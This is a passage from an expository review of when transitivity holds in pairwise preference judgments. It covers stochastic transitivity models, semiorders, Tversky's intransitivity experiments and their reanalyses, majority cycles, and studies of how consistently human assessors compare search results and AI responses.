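| Mixture of rankings | 0.4 to 1 | A lower bound, but no direction | 0 to 1 |
| Weak | 0.5 to 1 | The direction | 0.5 to 1 |
| Moderate | 0.6 to 1 | The direction and a lower bound | 0.6 to 1 |
| Strong | 0.8 to 1 | The direction and a higher lower bound | 0.6 to 1 |
| Thurstone | 0.863 | The exact probability | 0.962 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.857 | The exact probability | 0.945 |

(Strictly, the weak condition allows P(A over C) to be exactly 0.5, in which case neither direction is right.)

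The assumptions differ much more in what they imply for the longer chain. In the score models, seven small advantages add up to a large one, so A beats H about 95% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees only that A beats H at least as often as any item in the chain beats the next. For a mixture of rankings, the guarantee weakens with every link. Each link can fail with probability 0.4, and over seven links these probabilities add up to more than 1, which leaves no lower bound above zero. With seven equally strong links, each would need a probability above about 0.93 for the researcher to infer even that A usually beats H.

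All of these calculations start from known choice probabilities. A researcher with only one answer per pair has to estimate them.

### Strong stochastic transitivity without scores

Assuming a score model brings exact predictions, but it rules out some reasonable patterns of choice. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with four cars that get 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Their order of comfort is the same, with the first car the most comfortable. A buyer always takes the more efficient car if it is better by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise goes mostly by comfort. Her choice probabilities might be:

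- car 1 over car 2: 0.75
- car 3 over car 4: 0.625
- car 1 over car 3: 0.875
- car 2 over car 4: 1

These are compatible with strong stochastic transitivity but not with any score model. Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4, so u₁ − u₂ must be greater than u₃ − u₄. Adding u₂ − u₃ to both sides gives u₁ − u₃ > u₂ − u₄. Car 1 should therefore beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but the rates are 87.5% and 100% respectively. No choice of F avoids this contradiction, because the argument assumes only that F never decreases. The cause is the same as with Mr. S., who also weighed two qualities and let one of them decide when the difference was large.

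Shah and colleagues prove that this misfit can be large for tables of any size from four items upwards. In simulations with 64 to 1,024 items, they generated answers from an enlarged version of the car table. The Thurstone model's error stayed roughly constant as the number of items grew, although every added item brought more data. The model also fitted badly when the better item of every pair won 90% of the time, however close the two were. These win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity because the rate across two steps, 0.9, is no lower than the rate for either step. A Bradley-Terry model would multiply the odds for the two steps, 9 by 9, and predict a win rate of 0.988.

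There is some evidence that real choices have this problem. Shah and colleagues quote a study by Ballinger and Wilcox, who rejected every score function they tried on their data but usually did not reject strong stochastic transitivity.

Shah and colleagues show that assuming only strong stochastic transitivity, which is weaker than assuming a score model such as Bradley-Terry or Thurstone, requires little extra data. They suppose that a researcher asks about each pair once and estimates the whole table of probabilities, and they measure the squared error averaged over the cells. For n items, the worst-case error under a score model shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Under strong stochastic transitivity alone, the best possible method has a worst-case error of at most a constant times (log n)²/n.

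The result extends to tables with missing comparisons. If the researcher includes each pair at random with probability p, the bounds grow by a factor of 1/p. With fifty items, asking for ten comparisons per item instead of all 49 would make the bounds about five times as large. The result doesn't cover a researcher who compares only neighbouring items in a line, because those pairs aren't chosen at random.

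The best method that Shah and colleagues analyse requires a lot of computation. It considers all tables that satisfy the strong condition for some order of the items, and picks the one that fits the answers most closely. Eight items have 40,320 possible orders, and fifteen have more than a trillion. Shah and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no fast algorithm can find the best fit. A quicker method, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of answers, has an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many items, compared with roughly twice as many for the best-fit method. Fitting a Thurstone or Bradley-Terry model is fast, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, provided that the model is true.

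Under moderate or weak stochastic transitivity, which relax the assumption further, the worst-case error stays above a fixed level however many items there are. For example, suppose eight items are ordered from A to H, and A, C, E and G may have a clear advantage over any of B, D, F and H that come later in the order. Every other advantage is tiny, with a probability barely above 0.5. Any chain from A to H through other items then includes a tiny advantage, such as A over C if it passes through C, or B over H if it passes through B. Even if a researcher knew the other 27 probabilities exactly, the moderate condition would allow P(A over H) to be anywhere from just above 0.5 to 1.

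This negative result is about probabilities. In the same example, the researcher still knows the direction of every cell, including the one for A and H. The weak condition is enough for someone who needs only directions, provided that she has repeated the asked comparisons often enough to get their directions right.

### Dropping transitivity altogether

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, assume neither scores nor any grade of stochastic transitivity. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for each pair are u_A − u_B. Lee and Chen let them take any values, as long as a few underlying patterns account for most of the table of log-odds.

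The simplest such pattern gives each item two numbers, a and b, and sets the log-odds of item i over item j to a_i b_j − b_i a_j. If b is 1 for every item, this is a_i − a_j, the Bradley-Terry model. But the pattern can produce cycles. For example, if A has the numbers (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87), then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 0.87, or about 70% of the time.

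Without transitivity, a short chain of answers supports no inference. Lee and Chen's method instead limits the overall complexity of the table. Suppose there are three items, A, B and C, and the only answers are for A against B and B against C. If the limit has any effect, the method sets the log-odds for A against C to zero, a probability of 0.5. It can fill in missing cells only when many other comparisons reveal the patterns. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(pn), where pn is roughly the number of other items each item is compared with. That is slower than the best rate under strong stochastic transitivity, but the same as for the quick method that Shah and colleagues analysed.

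Lee and Chen tested the model on professional matches in tennis and in StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which players choose among many types of combat unit. They held back 30% of the matches and predicted the winners from the rest:

| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs who had met at least once | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Correct predictions, Lee and Chen | 76.6% | 65.2% |
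| Correct predictions, Bradley-Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

In StarCraft, a player's strategy can be good against one opponent and bad against another. A model that allowed for this was five percentage points more accurate in its predictions than a simpler model that assumed transitivity. In tennis, the simpler model did slightly better. Lee and Chen suggest that top tennis players have to be good all-rounders because opponents quickly exploit any weakness.

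Lee and Chen also report that 70% of all sets of three StarCraft players violate stochastic transitivity, but they mean the strong condition. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time, the three players violate it because 75% is less than 80%, even though their order is clear. Only a cycle would reverse an inferred comparison, and the share of cycles, which Lee and Chen don't give, must be smaller than 70%. If the win probabilities were independent and random, 75% of triples would violate the strong condition. A quarter of all triples would be cycles, and in two thirds of the rest the largest advantage would not be the one between the best and worst players. The 70% is also based on estimated probabilities, mostly for pairs of players who had never met, so some of the violations may be estimation errors.

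Matches between players also give only indirect evidence about raters. Lee and Chen leave comparisons by raters to future work, because the model would have to allow for differences in raters' reliability.

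## Ties, several criteria and several raters: where transitivity fails

In StarCraft, cycles arise because a strategy that beats one opponent can lose to another. Transitivity can also fail, for other reasons, when raters compare essays or documents. A rater may miss small differences or weigh one merit against another, and a researcher may combine answers from different raters.

### Differences too small to notice

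In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce described a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose there are 401 cups in a row, starting at one cube, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so he would call all 400 neighbouring pairs ties. If ties were transitive, the first cup would tie with the last, but the last has five cubes and he prefers the first.

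Luce called this kind of preference a semiorder. Each item x has a score u(x), and the rater has a threshold ε. She prefers x to y if u(x) − u(y) is greater than ε, and she reports a tie if the scores differ by ε or less.

Strict preferences in a semiorder are transitive. If someone prefers x to y and y to z, both gaps exceed the threshold ε, so the gap between x and z exceeds 2ε and she prefers x to z. Ties are not transitive, because two gaps of at most ε can add up to more than ε. Someone with a sweet tooth who notices only differences above 1.5 grams will find 7 grams of sugar equal to 8, and 8 equal to 9, but will prefer 9 grams to 7.

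Some chains that contain ties still support an inference. Each strict answer adds more than ε to the gap, and each tie can take away at most ε. For a chain from x to z in which all the strict answers point the same way, the result depends on how many there are of each:

| Strict answers minus ties | What follows about x and z |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | She prefers x to z |
| 0 | x has the higher score, but she may report a tie |
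| −1 | She does not prefer z to x |
| −2 or less | Nothing |

If x beats y, y ties with w, and w beats z, then x beats z. But if x ties with y and y beats z, a rater might call x and z equal, whereas the ordinary transitivity rule would have filled in "x over z".

Asking only about neighbours, which worked well for the eight items A to H, works badly when the rater reports small gaps as ties. Suppose neighbouring items are one step apart and the rater notices only gaps of more than 1.5 steps. The seven neighbour questions then produce seven ties, and chaining them fills the other 21 cells with ties, all of them wrong. Six questions about items two steps apart (A and C, C and E, E and G, B and D, D and F, F and H) would produce six strict preferences, from which transitivity would correctly infer six more.

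Many projects don't let raters report a tie. Regenwetter and colleagues think it unrealistic to rule out indifference when the options involve complicated trade-offs. A rater who sees no difference then has to guess, and her guesses look like any other answer. Suppose she can't tell A from B or B from C, but would always pick A over C. If her two guesses form a chain, it is as likely to give the wrong answer about A and C as the right one. The same was true of the rater who tossed a coin, but here asking about A and C directly would have given the right answer. Repeating the other two questions doesn't help, because gaps too small for her to notice don't affect her answers, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model even small gaps do.

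Regenwetter and colleagues also mention a follow-up experiment in which people could declare two options equal. A mixture of rankings with ties accounted for the answers. Ties are transitive within each of those rankings, so the experiment gave no evidence that explaining the answers requires a semiorder. But the ranking can change from one question to the next, so two ties declared at different times don't imply a third.

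### One merit decides until the difference is small

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience. The employer knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable, so he treats two applicants as equally bright unless their scores differ by more than 3 points. In that case he takes the more experienced one. Suppose that he has three applicants:

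| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 |
| B | 123 | 4 |
| C | 126 | 2 |

A and B are within 3 points of each other, so he prefers A for the extra experience. He prefers B to C for the same reason. But C is 6 points ahead of A, so he prefers C to A.

This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means ordered like words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. "Semiorder" means that scores count as equal when they differ by less than a threshold. Mr. S. used much the same rule to choose among his three jobs.

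If there were eight applicants, A to H, each 3 points brighter and somewhat less experienced than the one before, asking only about neighbours would rank A first and H last. All 21 inferred cells would then favour the more experienced applicant. If asked directly, the employer would pick the brighter applicant in all 21, because those pairs differ by at least 6 points.

A car buyer in Tversky's paper makes a similar mistake. He intends to buy the simplest model for $2,089. Adding power steering brings the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible to him, as do $47 for a radio and $64 for power brakes. Eventually he has a fully equipped car for $2,593, and realises that he would rather have the simplest model than pay $504 for the extras.

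The employer ignores part of the information in every choice, but cycles don't require that. Tversky's more general model has the rater compare two items attribute by attribute. She turns each difference d into an advantage or disadvantage, φ(d), and prefers x to y if the total is positive:

φ₁(d₁) + φ₂(d₂) + … > 0

Suppose that A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2 for quality and 3, 1.5 and 0 for cheapness. When the rater compares two of them, she leaves the difference in cheapness as it is but squares the difference in quality, because a big improvement impresses her disproportionately. A beats B, since A's advantage of 1.5 in cheapness outweighs B's advantage of 1 in quality, and B beats C by the same margin. But C beats A, since C's advantage in quality counts as 4 and A's advantage in cheapness is 3.

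Tversky proves that with three or more attributes, a rater who follows this model is transitive over all possible items only if every φ is a straight line. With two attributes, the functions may curve, but both must have the same shape apart from a change of units. When every φ is a straight line, the model reduces to giving each item a single score. A single score per item can never reproduce a cycle, and neither can the reward functions that *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes for training language models. Even if a rater's φ functions don't meet these conditions, a particular table may contain no cycle, because its items may be too few or too far apart.

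The way items are presented may also affect whether preferences are transitive. Tversky argues that people tend to judge each item as a whole when they see the items one after another, and to compare attribute by attribute when they see the attributes one after another. In an election campaign, for example, each candidate could set out all his views in turn, or all the candidates could address each issue in turn. Tversky didn't test this, but it suggests that anyone who plans to rely on transitivity would do better to show raters one whole item at a time.

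### Tversky's gambles

Tversky designed five gambles to test whether he could produce reliable cycles. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, ending with gamble e, which offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The cards stated the prize in figures but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc. This made small differences in the chance hard to judge, so he expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

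He first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates by asking them three times about each of the four neighbouring pairs and about a against e. Eight students qualified for the main experiment by preferring the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and preferring e to a. They came back once a week for five weeks and answered each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in.

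Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five by Tversky's test. Participant 1 picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, and d over e 85%. Chaining these four majorities would fill in "a over e", but participant 1 picked e over a in 17 of the 20 direct comparisons.

Tversky then had 36 other students choose between imaginary college applicants, who had scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told the students that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to suggesting the employer's rule. He kept the 15 students whose first answers fitted the rule, and spaced new applicants according to the threshold he had estimated for these students. Cycles appeared in 31% of all sets of three applicants. The expected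 share was 20% under weak stochastic transitivity and 30% under a lexicographic semiorder.

Both experiments selected participants who seemed likely to be intransitive and used items designed to produce intransitive choices. Tversky points out that this doesn't matter when testing whether a given person is consistently intransitive. But it does mean the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary raters, such as judges of search results, are intransitive.

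### Later analyses of the same gambles

Tversky's significance test uses the standard chi-square distribution, which is wrong when someone's answers violate weak stochastic transitivity. In that case, the transitive probabilities that best fit the answers lie exactly on the boundary of what the condition allows. Regenwetter and colleagues report that Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985 and found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues counted over 600 citations of Tversky in the 20 years before their own paper, and fewer than 25 of the correction. Some later Bayesian analyses again favoured Tversky's conclusion, but they object that the first of these did not consider mixtures of rankings.

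Their own reanalysis tests whether each participant could have drawn a fresh transitive ranking for every question. Six of the eight gave answers that no mixture of transitive rankings allows, but chance could easily explain five of these violations, including Participant 1's. This student picked a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85%, so the triangle inequality requires a over e at least 30% of the time, or six times in 20. The student picked a over e only three times, but the overall test gave a p-value of 0.34.

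Even if participant 1 had a transitive ranking at every moment, the "a over e" inferred by transitivity would still have contradicted most of the answers.

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They raised the prizes to 2007 values, ranging from $22.40 to $28.00, and added a second set of cash gambles with equal expected value and a third set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student again answered every pair 20 times. Only one student significantly violated the mixture model, in both cash sets but not in the third set. The test was reasonably sensitive, since it detected about 77% of simulated violators. But the adviser in Jim's story would also pass it, despite her majority cycle, so the replication doesn't show how often a chained answer would have been correct.

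Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak, but argues that choice proportions can't show whether preferences are transitive. In his invented data, a person answers the same three pairs 200 times, picking A over B 79.5% of the time, B over C 60%, and C over A 59.5%. A mixture of transitive rankings can produce these proportions. But the person's most common set of answers, given 71 times, is the cycle A over B, B over C, and C over A. The person picks both A over B and B over C 96 times, and inferring A over C would be wrong in 71 of them.

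Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed during one round of questions and that each answer has a probability e of being wrong. The true preferences need not be transitive. Birnbaum estimates e by asking the same question twice in a round. The two answers differ if exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If 32% of the repeated answers differ, the estimate of e is 0.2.

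Repeating the questions also separates mistakes from genuine cycles. Someone whose true ranking is A, B, C and who errs on 20% of answers will produce a cycle in 16% of rounds, but will produce the same cycle in two consecutive rounds less than 2% of the time. Someone with a truly cyclic preference and the same error rate would do so about 26% of the time.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, used this method to test hundreds of people on Tversky's gambles. Very few repeated an intransitive pattern, though slightly more did when a pie chart without numbers showed the chance of winning, as on Tversky's cards. Most of the people who repeated an intransitive pattern also let one attribute affect how much the other counted, which a lexicographic semiorder rules out. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked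 designs* found systematic violations of transitivity in very few people across three experiments with other gambles.

Researchers still disagree about which model to use. The test of Regenwetter and colleagues assumes that answers to different questions are independent, but Birnbaum presented evidence that they are not. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, answer that his tests have unknown false-alarm rates and that the tests' results don't replicate within participants. *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, a reply to another of Birnbaum's reanalyses, calls the true-and-error model logically coherent but notes that not everyone thinks it uniquely suited to testing transitivity.

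The part of this dispute that matters for filling in a table is how quickly a rater's ranking can change. Jim could apply transitivity to answers his adviser gave on a single day, but if a rater draws a new ranking for each question, even two answers given a minute apart may not be safe to combine.

### Several raters and majority cycles

Jim's adviser produced a majority cycle by using a different ranking on each of three days. Three people can do the same by disagreeing, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785. Suppose that Kim, Max and Sue each answer two questions, A against B and B against C:

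| Rater | Ranking | First answer | Second answer | Inferred from the two | Answer if asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | A, B, C | A over B | B over C | A over C | A over C |
| Max | B, C, A | B over A | B over C | none | C over A |
| Sue | C, A, B | A over B | C over B | none | C over A |

Two of the three people prefer C to A, but a researcher who pools the answers before applying transitivity infers that the group prefers A to C, because two-thirds prefer A to B and two-thirds prefer B to C. The inference can be wrong even for the people whose answers it combines. Sue prefers A to B and Max prefers B to C, but both prefer C to A.

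Inferring preferences separately for each rater avoids this. Kim's two answers correctly imply A over C. The other two rows stay empty because neither Max's answers nor Sue's form a chain. If the raters' preferences are transitive and they answer without error, every cell filled this way is correct.

But pooling the filled cells can reintroduce the error. Only Kim's preference between A and C has been filled in, so the pooled result is one to nothing for A. The researcher has to ask Max and Sue about that pair before counting, for a total of eight questions instead of nine. If all rankings are equally common, two questions determine the third preference for only one rater in three.

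The researcher can honestly leave the cells empty as long as they report a range. Given the answers to the first two questions, one, two or all three raters could prefer A to C.

Pooling first can be safe when the majorities are large. The triangle inequality holds for a group of transitive people as it does for one rater with a changing ranking, so if the share who prefer A to B and the share who prefer B to C add up to more than 150%, a majority must prefer A to C. This holds only if the same people answer both questions, or at least if the two groups are large random samples from the same population.

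Inferring within each rater has its own weak point, which is that the raters themselves must be transitive. Pooled figures can't confirm this. Birnbaum gives two examples of 100 sets of answers. He presents them as repetitions by one person, but the arithmetic is the same for 100 people:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
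| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Cycle: B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| Share for A over B | 66% | 66% |
| Share for B over C | 67% | 66% |
| Share for C over A | 67% | 66% |

Suppose the researcher asks everyone only about A against B and B against C. The two groups' pooled shares are almost identical. In the first group, 33 people's answers form a chain, and all 33 inferences are right. In the second, everyone's answers form a chain, but all 100 inferences are wrong.

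This limits what we can learn from the 107 sets of pooled answers that Regenwetter and colleagues collected from earlier experiments. Only 12 sets fell outside what a population of people with transitive rankings could produce, four of them significantly. But a population of people with cyclic preferences, like the second group, would also have passed this test.

### Warning signs for a designer

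Near-equal items produce frequent ties or, when the rater must choose, reversed answers to repeated questions. Spacing the items more widely can help. When Tversky showed 36 new students his original gambles, 13 met the criterion he had used to screen for intransitivity. When he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, six did. Shrinking the steps in the prize also reduced the number, to eight.

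Trade-offs can make transitivity fail when the order by one merit is roughly the reverse of the order by another. In all of Tversky's sets, the gambles with larger prizes had smaller chances of winning, and the brighter applicants had lower scores for stability and social facility. If one item is better than another in every respect, both the employer's rule and the attribute-by-attribute model rank it higher, so it is safe to infer preferences along a chain of such comparisons. Otherwise the designer can copy Tversky's screening and ask a few raters to compare the two ends of a chain as well as its links.

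Raters probably won't point out their own intransitive preferences. None of the students who chose between applicants realised that their preferences were intransitive, and a few emphatically denied it. When Tversky explained the employer's rule to one of them, the student called it a reasonable way to choose. Tversky cites a 1965 study of business executives by MacCrimmon as evidence that people who see their own cycles tend to change their answers to remove them. A rater who is shown the inferred comparison may therefore agree with it even if she would have chosen differently unprompted.

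With several raters, transitivity can fail when the comparisons in a chain come from different people. A designer can detect such chains only if the table records who gave each answer. When each person answers only one question, as crowd workers often do, no single person's answers form a chain, so every inference depends on the pooled majorities.

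## How often human comparisons are transitive

A rater who answers every comparison by tossing a coin will still be transitive on 75% of triples on average, because her three answers about A, B and C can come out in eight equally likely ways and only two of those are cycles. A study that finds 80% transitivity has therefore found only slightly more than chance would produce.

### Circular triads

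In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring a rater's inconsistency by counting circular triads, meaning sets of three items for which the rater's answers form a cycle. Counting them requires only each item's number of wins. In a transitive triple, exactly one item beats both of the others, and an item with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Summing this over all items gives the number of transitive triples, and the remaining triples are circular.

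Eight items make 56 triples. If the answers follow the ranking from A to H, the items have 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. An item with w wins beats both other items in w(w − 1)/2 triples. These add up to 21 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 56, so there are no circular triads. If the rater gives the same answers except that she prefers H to A, then A has six wins and H has one. The sum falls to 50, which leaves six circular triads, one for each item between A and H.

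Coin tosses make a quarter of the triples circular, or 14 out of 56 on average. The most that eight items can produce is 20, when four items win four times and the other four win three times. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by this maximum:

| Answers about eight items | Circular triads | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect ranking | 0 | 1 |
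| The same, but with H over A | 6 | 0.7 |
| Coin tosses, on average | 14 | 0.3 |
| The most cyclic table | 20 | 0 |

If coin tosses decided every comparison, the coefficient would average 3/(n + 2) for an even number of items n. A coefficient of 0.3 is therefore no better than chance for eight items, but it is much better than chance for fifty, where the average is about 0.06.

Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith had chosen triads only for simplicity and convenience, and had not considered counting single answers. The choice matters for the rater who prefers H to A, because she has six circular triads but would have to change only one answer to restore the ranking. If her only error were instead to prefer H to G, both counts would be zero, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking produces another ranking.

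### From triples to inferred comparisons

The share of transitive triples is not the share of inferred comparisons that are right. In a transitive triple, only one pair of answers forms a chain, and it leads to the right third answer. In a circular triad, all three pairs of answers form chains, and each leads to the wrong one. If c is the share of circular triads, the share of chains that lead to a wrong answer is therefore 3c/(1 + 2c). ("Wrong" here means that the rater gave the opposite answer when asked directly, and the formula gives equal weight to every chain in the table.)

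| Transitive triples | Inferred comparisons that contradict the direct answer |
|---|---|
| 75% (coin tosses) | 50% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 96% | 11% |
| 99% | 3% |

### Six trained assessors

The highest figure for transitivity comes from experienced judges. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) had six Microsoft employees compare web pages for 51 queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine. The pages for each query were the top five from each of three search engines, which gave between five and 15 different pages, 11.9 on average. Two assessors compared the pages for each query in pairs and could not rate two pages as equal.

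Carterette and colleagues then checked how often an assessor who preferred i to j and j to k also preferred i to k. This held more than 99% of the time on average, and at least 98% of the time for each assessor. Their description suggests that they counted chains (i over j, j over k). In that case, about 1% of inferred comparisons would have been wrong. If they counted sets of three items instead, about 3% would have been wrong, because each cycle contains three chains.

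Yet two assessors who compared the same two pages agreed only about 75% of the time. If both had been trying to report the same true order, with the same error rate e on every pair, a triple would be circular with probability e(1 − e). This is half the rate at which two answers about a pair differ in Birnbaum's model. Since the assessors disagreed on about 25% of pairs, about 12% of their triples should have been circular, but 1% or fewer were.

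This is probably partly because each assessor had her own fairly stable ranking. Most queries were vague, and someone who searches for "binghamton" might want the city or its university. An assessor who always prefers pages about the university will be transitive, but will disagree with one who prefers pages about the city. In that case, her answers can be used to infer her own other preferences but not her colleague's. Assessors may also have disagreed mostly about pages of similar quality, where reversed answers create few cycles.

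The interface may also have raised the transitivity figure. After each answer, the preferred page stayed on the screen and the assessor compared it with the next page in a fixed random order. Once that page had been compared with all the others, she started a new round with the next two pages. If an assessor always kept the page already on the screen, the first page she chose would beat every other page, the next would beat all the remaining ones, and so on. Her answers would be transitive on 100% of triples even if she read nothing after the first page of each round.

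There is no reason to suspect experienced assessors of doing this, but a weaker bias towards the page on the screen could also make their answers more consistent. So could memory, since an assessor who judges the same page several times in a row can reuse her first impression of it. The timings suggest that assessors did reuse their impressions, since the median comparison took 2.9 seconds overall but 3.9 seconds when a page appeared for the first time.

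Another feature may have had the opposite effect. Assessors could mark a page as "Bad" if it was spam, was clearly irrelevant or had failed to load. This excluded the page from later comparisons, which removed some of the easiest questions.

A researcher who asks about scattered pairs on different days should therefore not assume that her raters will reach 99%.

### Twelve queries and a crowd

Hui and Berberich tested whether preferences stay transitive when different people compare the three pairs in a triple. They took 12 queries from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests of search systems. For each query they chose 12 documents, of which TREC's judges had graded four not relevant, four relevant and four highly relevant. Workers on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing site, compared all of each query's 66 pairs. At least three workers judged each pair, and their votes, weighted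 if necessary by accuracy on test questions, decided the answer.

When the workers had to pick one document, 96% of the triples were transitive. For individual queries, the share ranged from 91% to 100%. The published counts add up to 97 circular triads among 2,640 triples. Each circular triad allows three inferences that contradict a direct verdict, while each transitive triple allows only one inference, which agrees, so about 10% of inferred comparisons would have contradicted the workers' direct verdict.

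That rate applies to majority votes. With only one worker per pair it would probably be worse, because voting removes some mistakes. For example, if each worker has a 20% chance of picking the wrong document, a majority of three picks the wrong one about 10% of the time, and the share of circular triads falls from 16% to 9%.

The workers did much worse in a second version of the task, which let them answer that the documents were equivalent. They used that answer 39% of the time, and only 75% of the triples were transitive. Hui and Berberich split the triples by the number of ties:

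| Ties in the triple | Share of triples | Transitive | Transitive by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 98% | 75% |
| One | 49% | 90% | 50% |
| Two or more | 29% | 32% | 18% |
| All triples | 100% | 75% | 45% |

The chance levels in the last column assume that each answer is independent and has a 39% chance of being a tie. With no ties, six of the eight equally likely outcomes are transitive. With one tie, say between A and B, the triple is transitive if A and B both beat C or both lose to it, which happens in two of four cases. With exactly two ties, the triple is never transitive, because A would tie with B and B with C while A and C differed. In the last group, which has two or three ties, only the triples with three ties are therefore transitive. Three ties have a probability of 0.39³, or 0.059, and exactly two have a probability of 3 × 0.39² × 0.61, or 0.278, so about 18% of the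 group is transitive by chance.

Of the 668 failures, 530 are triples with two ties and one preference. Even a perfectly consistent rater can produce such triples, as in the row of sugared coffees.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) suggests that differing chance levels may explain why the workers looked transitive in the first version and intransitive in the second. If all three answers are equally likely, 13 of the 27 possible triples are transitive, or 48%, compared with 75% when ties are not allowed. The paper corrects for this with (observed − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 1 for perfect transitivity and 0 at the chance level. The corrected scores are 0.84 for the first version and 0.52 for the second, so chance accounts for only part of the difference.

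### Sorting triples by an answer nobody has

Hui and Berberich conclude that transitivity holds when a triple contains at most one tie, and that only chains of two ties are unsafe. This makes filling in a missing cell look safer than it is, because counting the ties in a triple requires all three answers and the researcher has only two.

If A ties with B and B beats C, for example, but the workers would have called A and C equivalent, inferring A over C is wrong. Yet the triple has two ties and so doesn't count against the 90% in the table. The published counts make it possible to sort the inferences by the two known answers instead:

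| The two known answers | Direct answer agrees | Direct answer is a tie | Direct answer is the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two preferences, ties not allowed | 90% | not allowed | 10% |
| Two preferences, ties allowed | 78% | 18% | 5% |
| One preference and one tie | 64% | 29% | 7% |

For two ties, the inference is a third tie, and the workers agreed with it 58% of the time.

When ties are allowed, a tie and a preference predict the third answer correctly only 64% of the time. Two preferences do so 78% of the time, compared with 98% in the earlier table. Most of the errors are mild, however. After two preferences, workers reversed the predicted preference in only 5% of cases, half as often as when they had to choose. Many doubtful comparisons that would otherwise be reversals become ties. Allowing ties may therefore suit a researcher who needs to know only that C is not better than A.

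Allowing ties also made the workers agree less. Hui and Berberich measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.50 when workers had to choose and 0.25 when they could declare a tie. Counting every tie as a vote for the first document, or every tie as a vote for the second, left kappa at about 0.25. But merging the two preferences into one answer, "not equivalent", lowered it to 0.07. The workers mostly disagreed about how large a difference has to be before it counts. The expert raters in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* also differed in this. One never declared a tie, and another declared one in 25.7% of comparisons. The raters who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

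### Health pages and AI responses

In the University of Waterloo thesis *An Investigation of Preference Judging Consistency*, Phan Minh recruited 40 people to compare documents on 30 topics from TREC's 2021 test on health misinformation. Finding the ten best documents for a topic took about twice as many comparisons as there were documents. For fifty documents, that would be about 100 of the 1,225 possible pairs.

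Such a short procedure leaves most triples incomplete, so it relies on transitivity without testing it much. In the thesis, Phan Minh instead examined whether people found the same top documents and kept to their own preferences, and concluded that one non-professional assessor is not enough to evaluate search systems. This fits Carterette and colleagues' finding that disagreement between people is a bigger problem than cycles within one person's answers.

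People's preferences were less stable in two recent studies of AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but if people erred equally often on every pair, changing their answers 32% of the time would imply circular triads in 16% of triples. More than a third of inferred comparisons would then contradict the direct answer.

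This estimate is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. Raters in the study could call one response "much better" or only "slightly better", and the "slightly better" answers were so unstable that the researchers left them out when testing their models. Errors concentrated in close pairs create fewer cycles than errors spread evenly over all pairs.

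Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency across whole sets of responses. They asked 20 graduate students to compare AI answers to a sample of 50 questions. Each question had six answers, making 15 pairs. Two students judged each pair, seeing the answers in different orders, so the study measures the consistency of a group. The six answers came from six models of very different ability in an easy set, and from a single model in a hard set.

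| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which the two students' answers conflicted | 14.5% | 33.2% |
| Fewest answers to change, out of 30, to leave a ranking | 2.2 | 6.5 |

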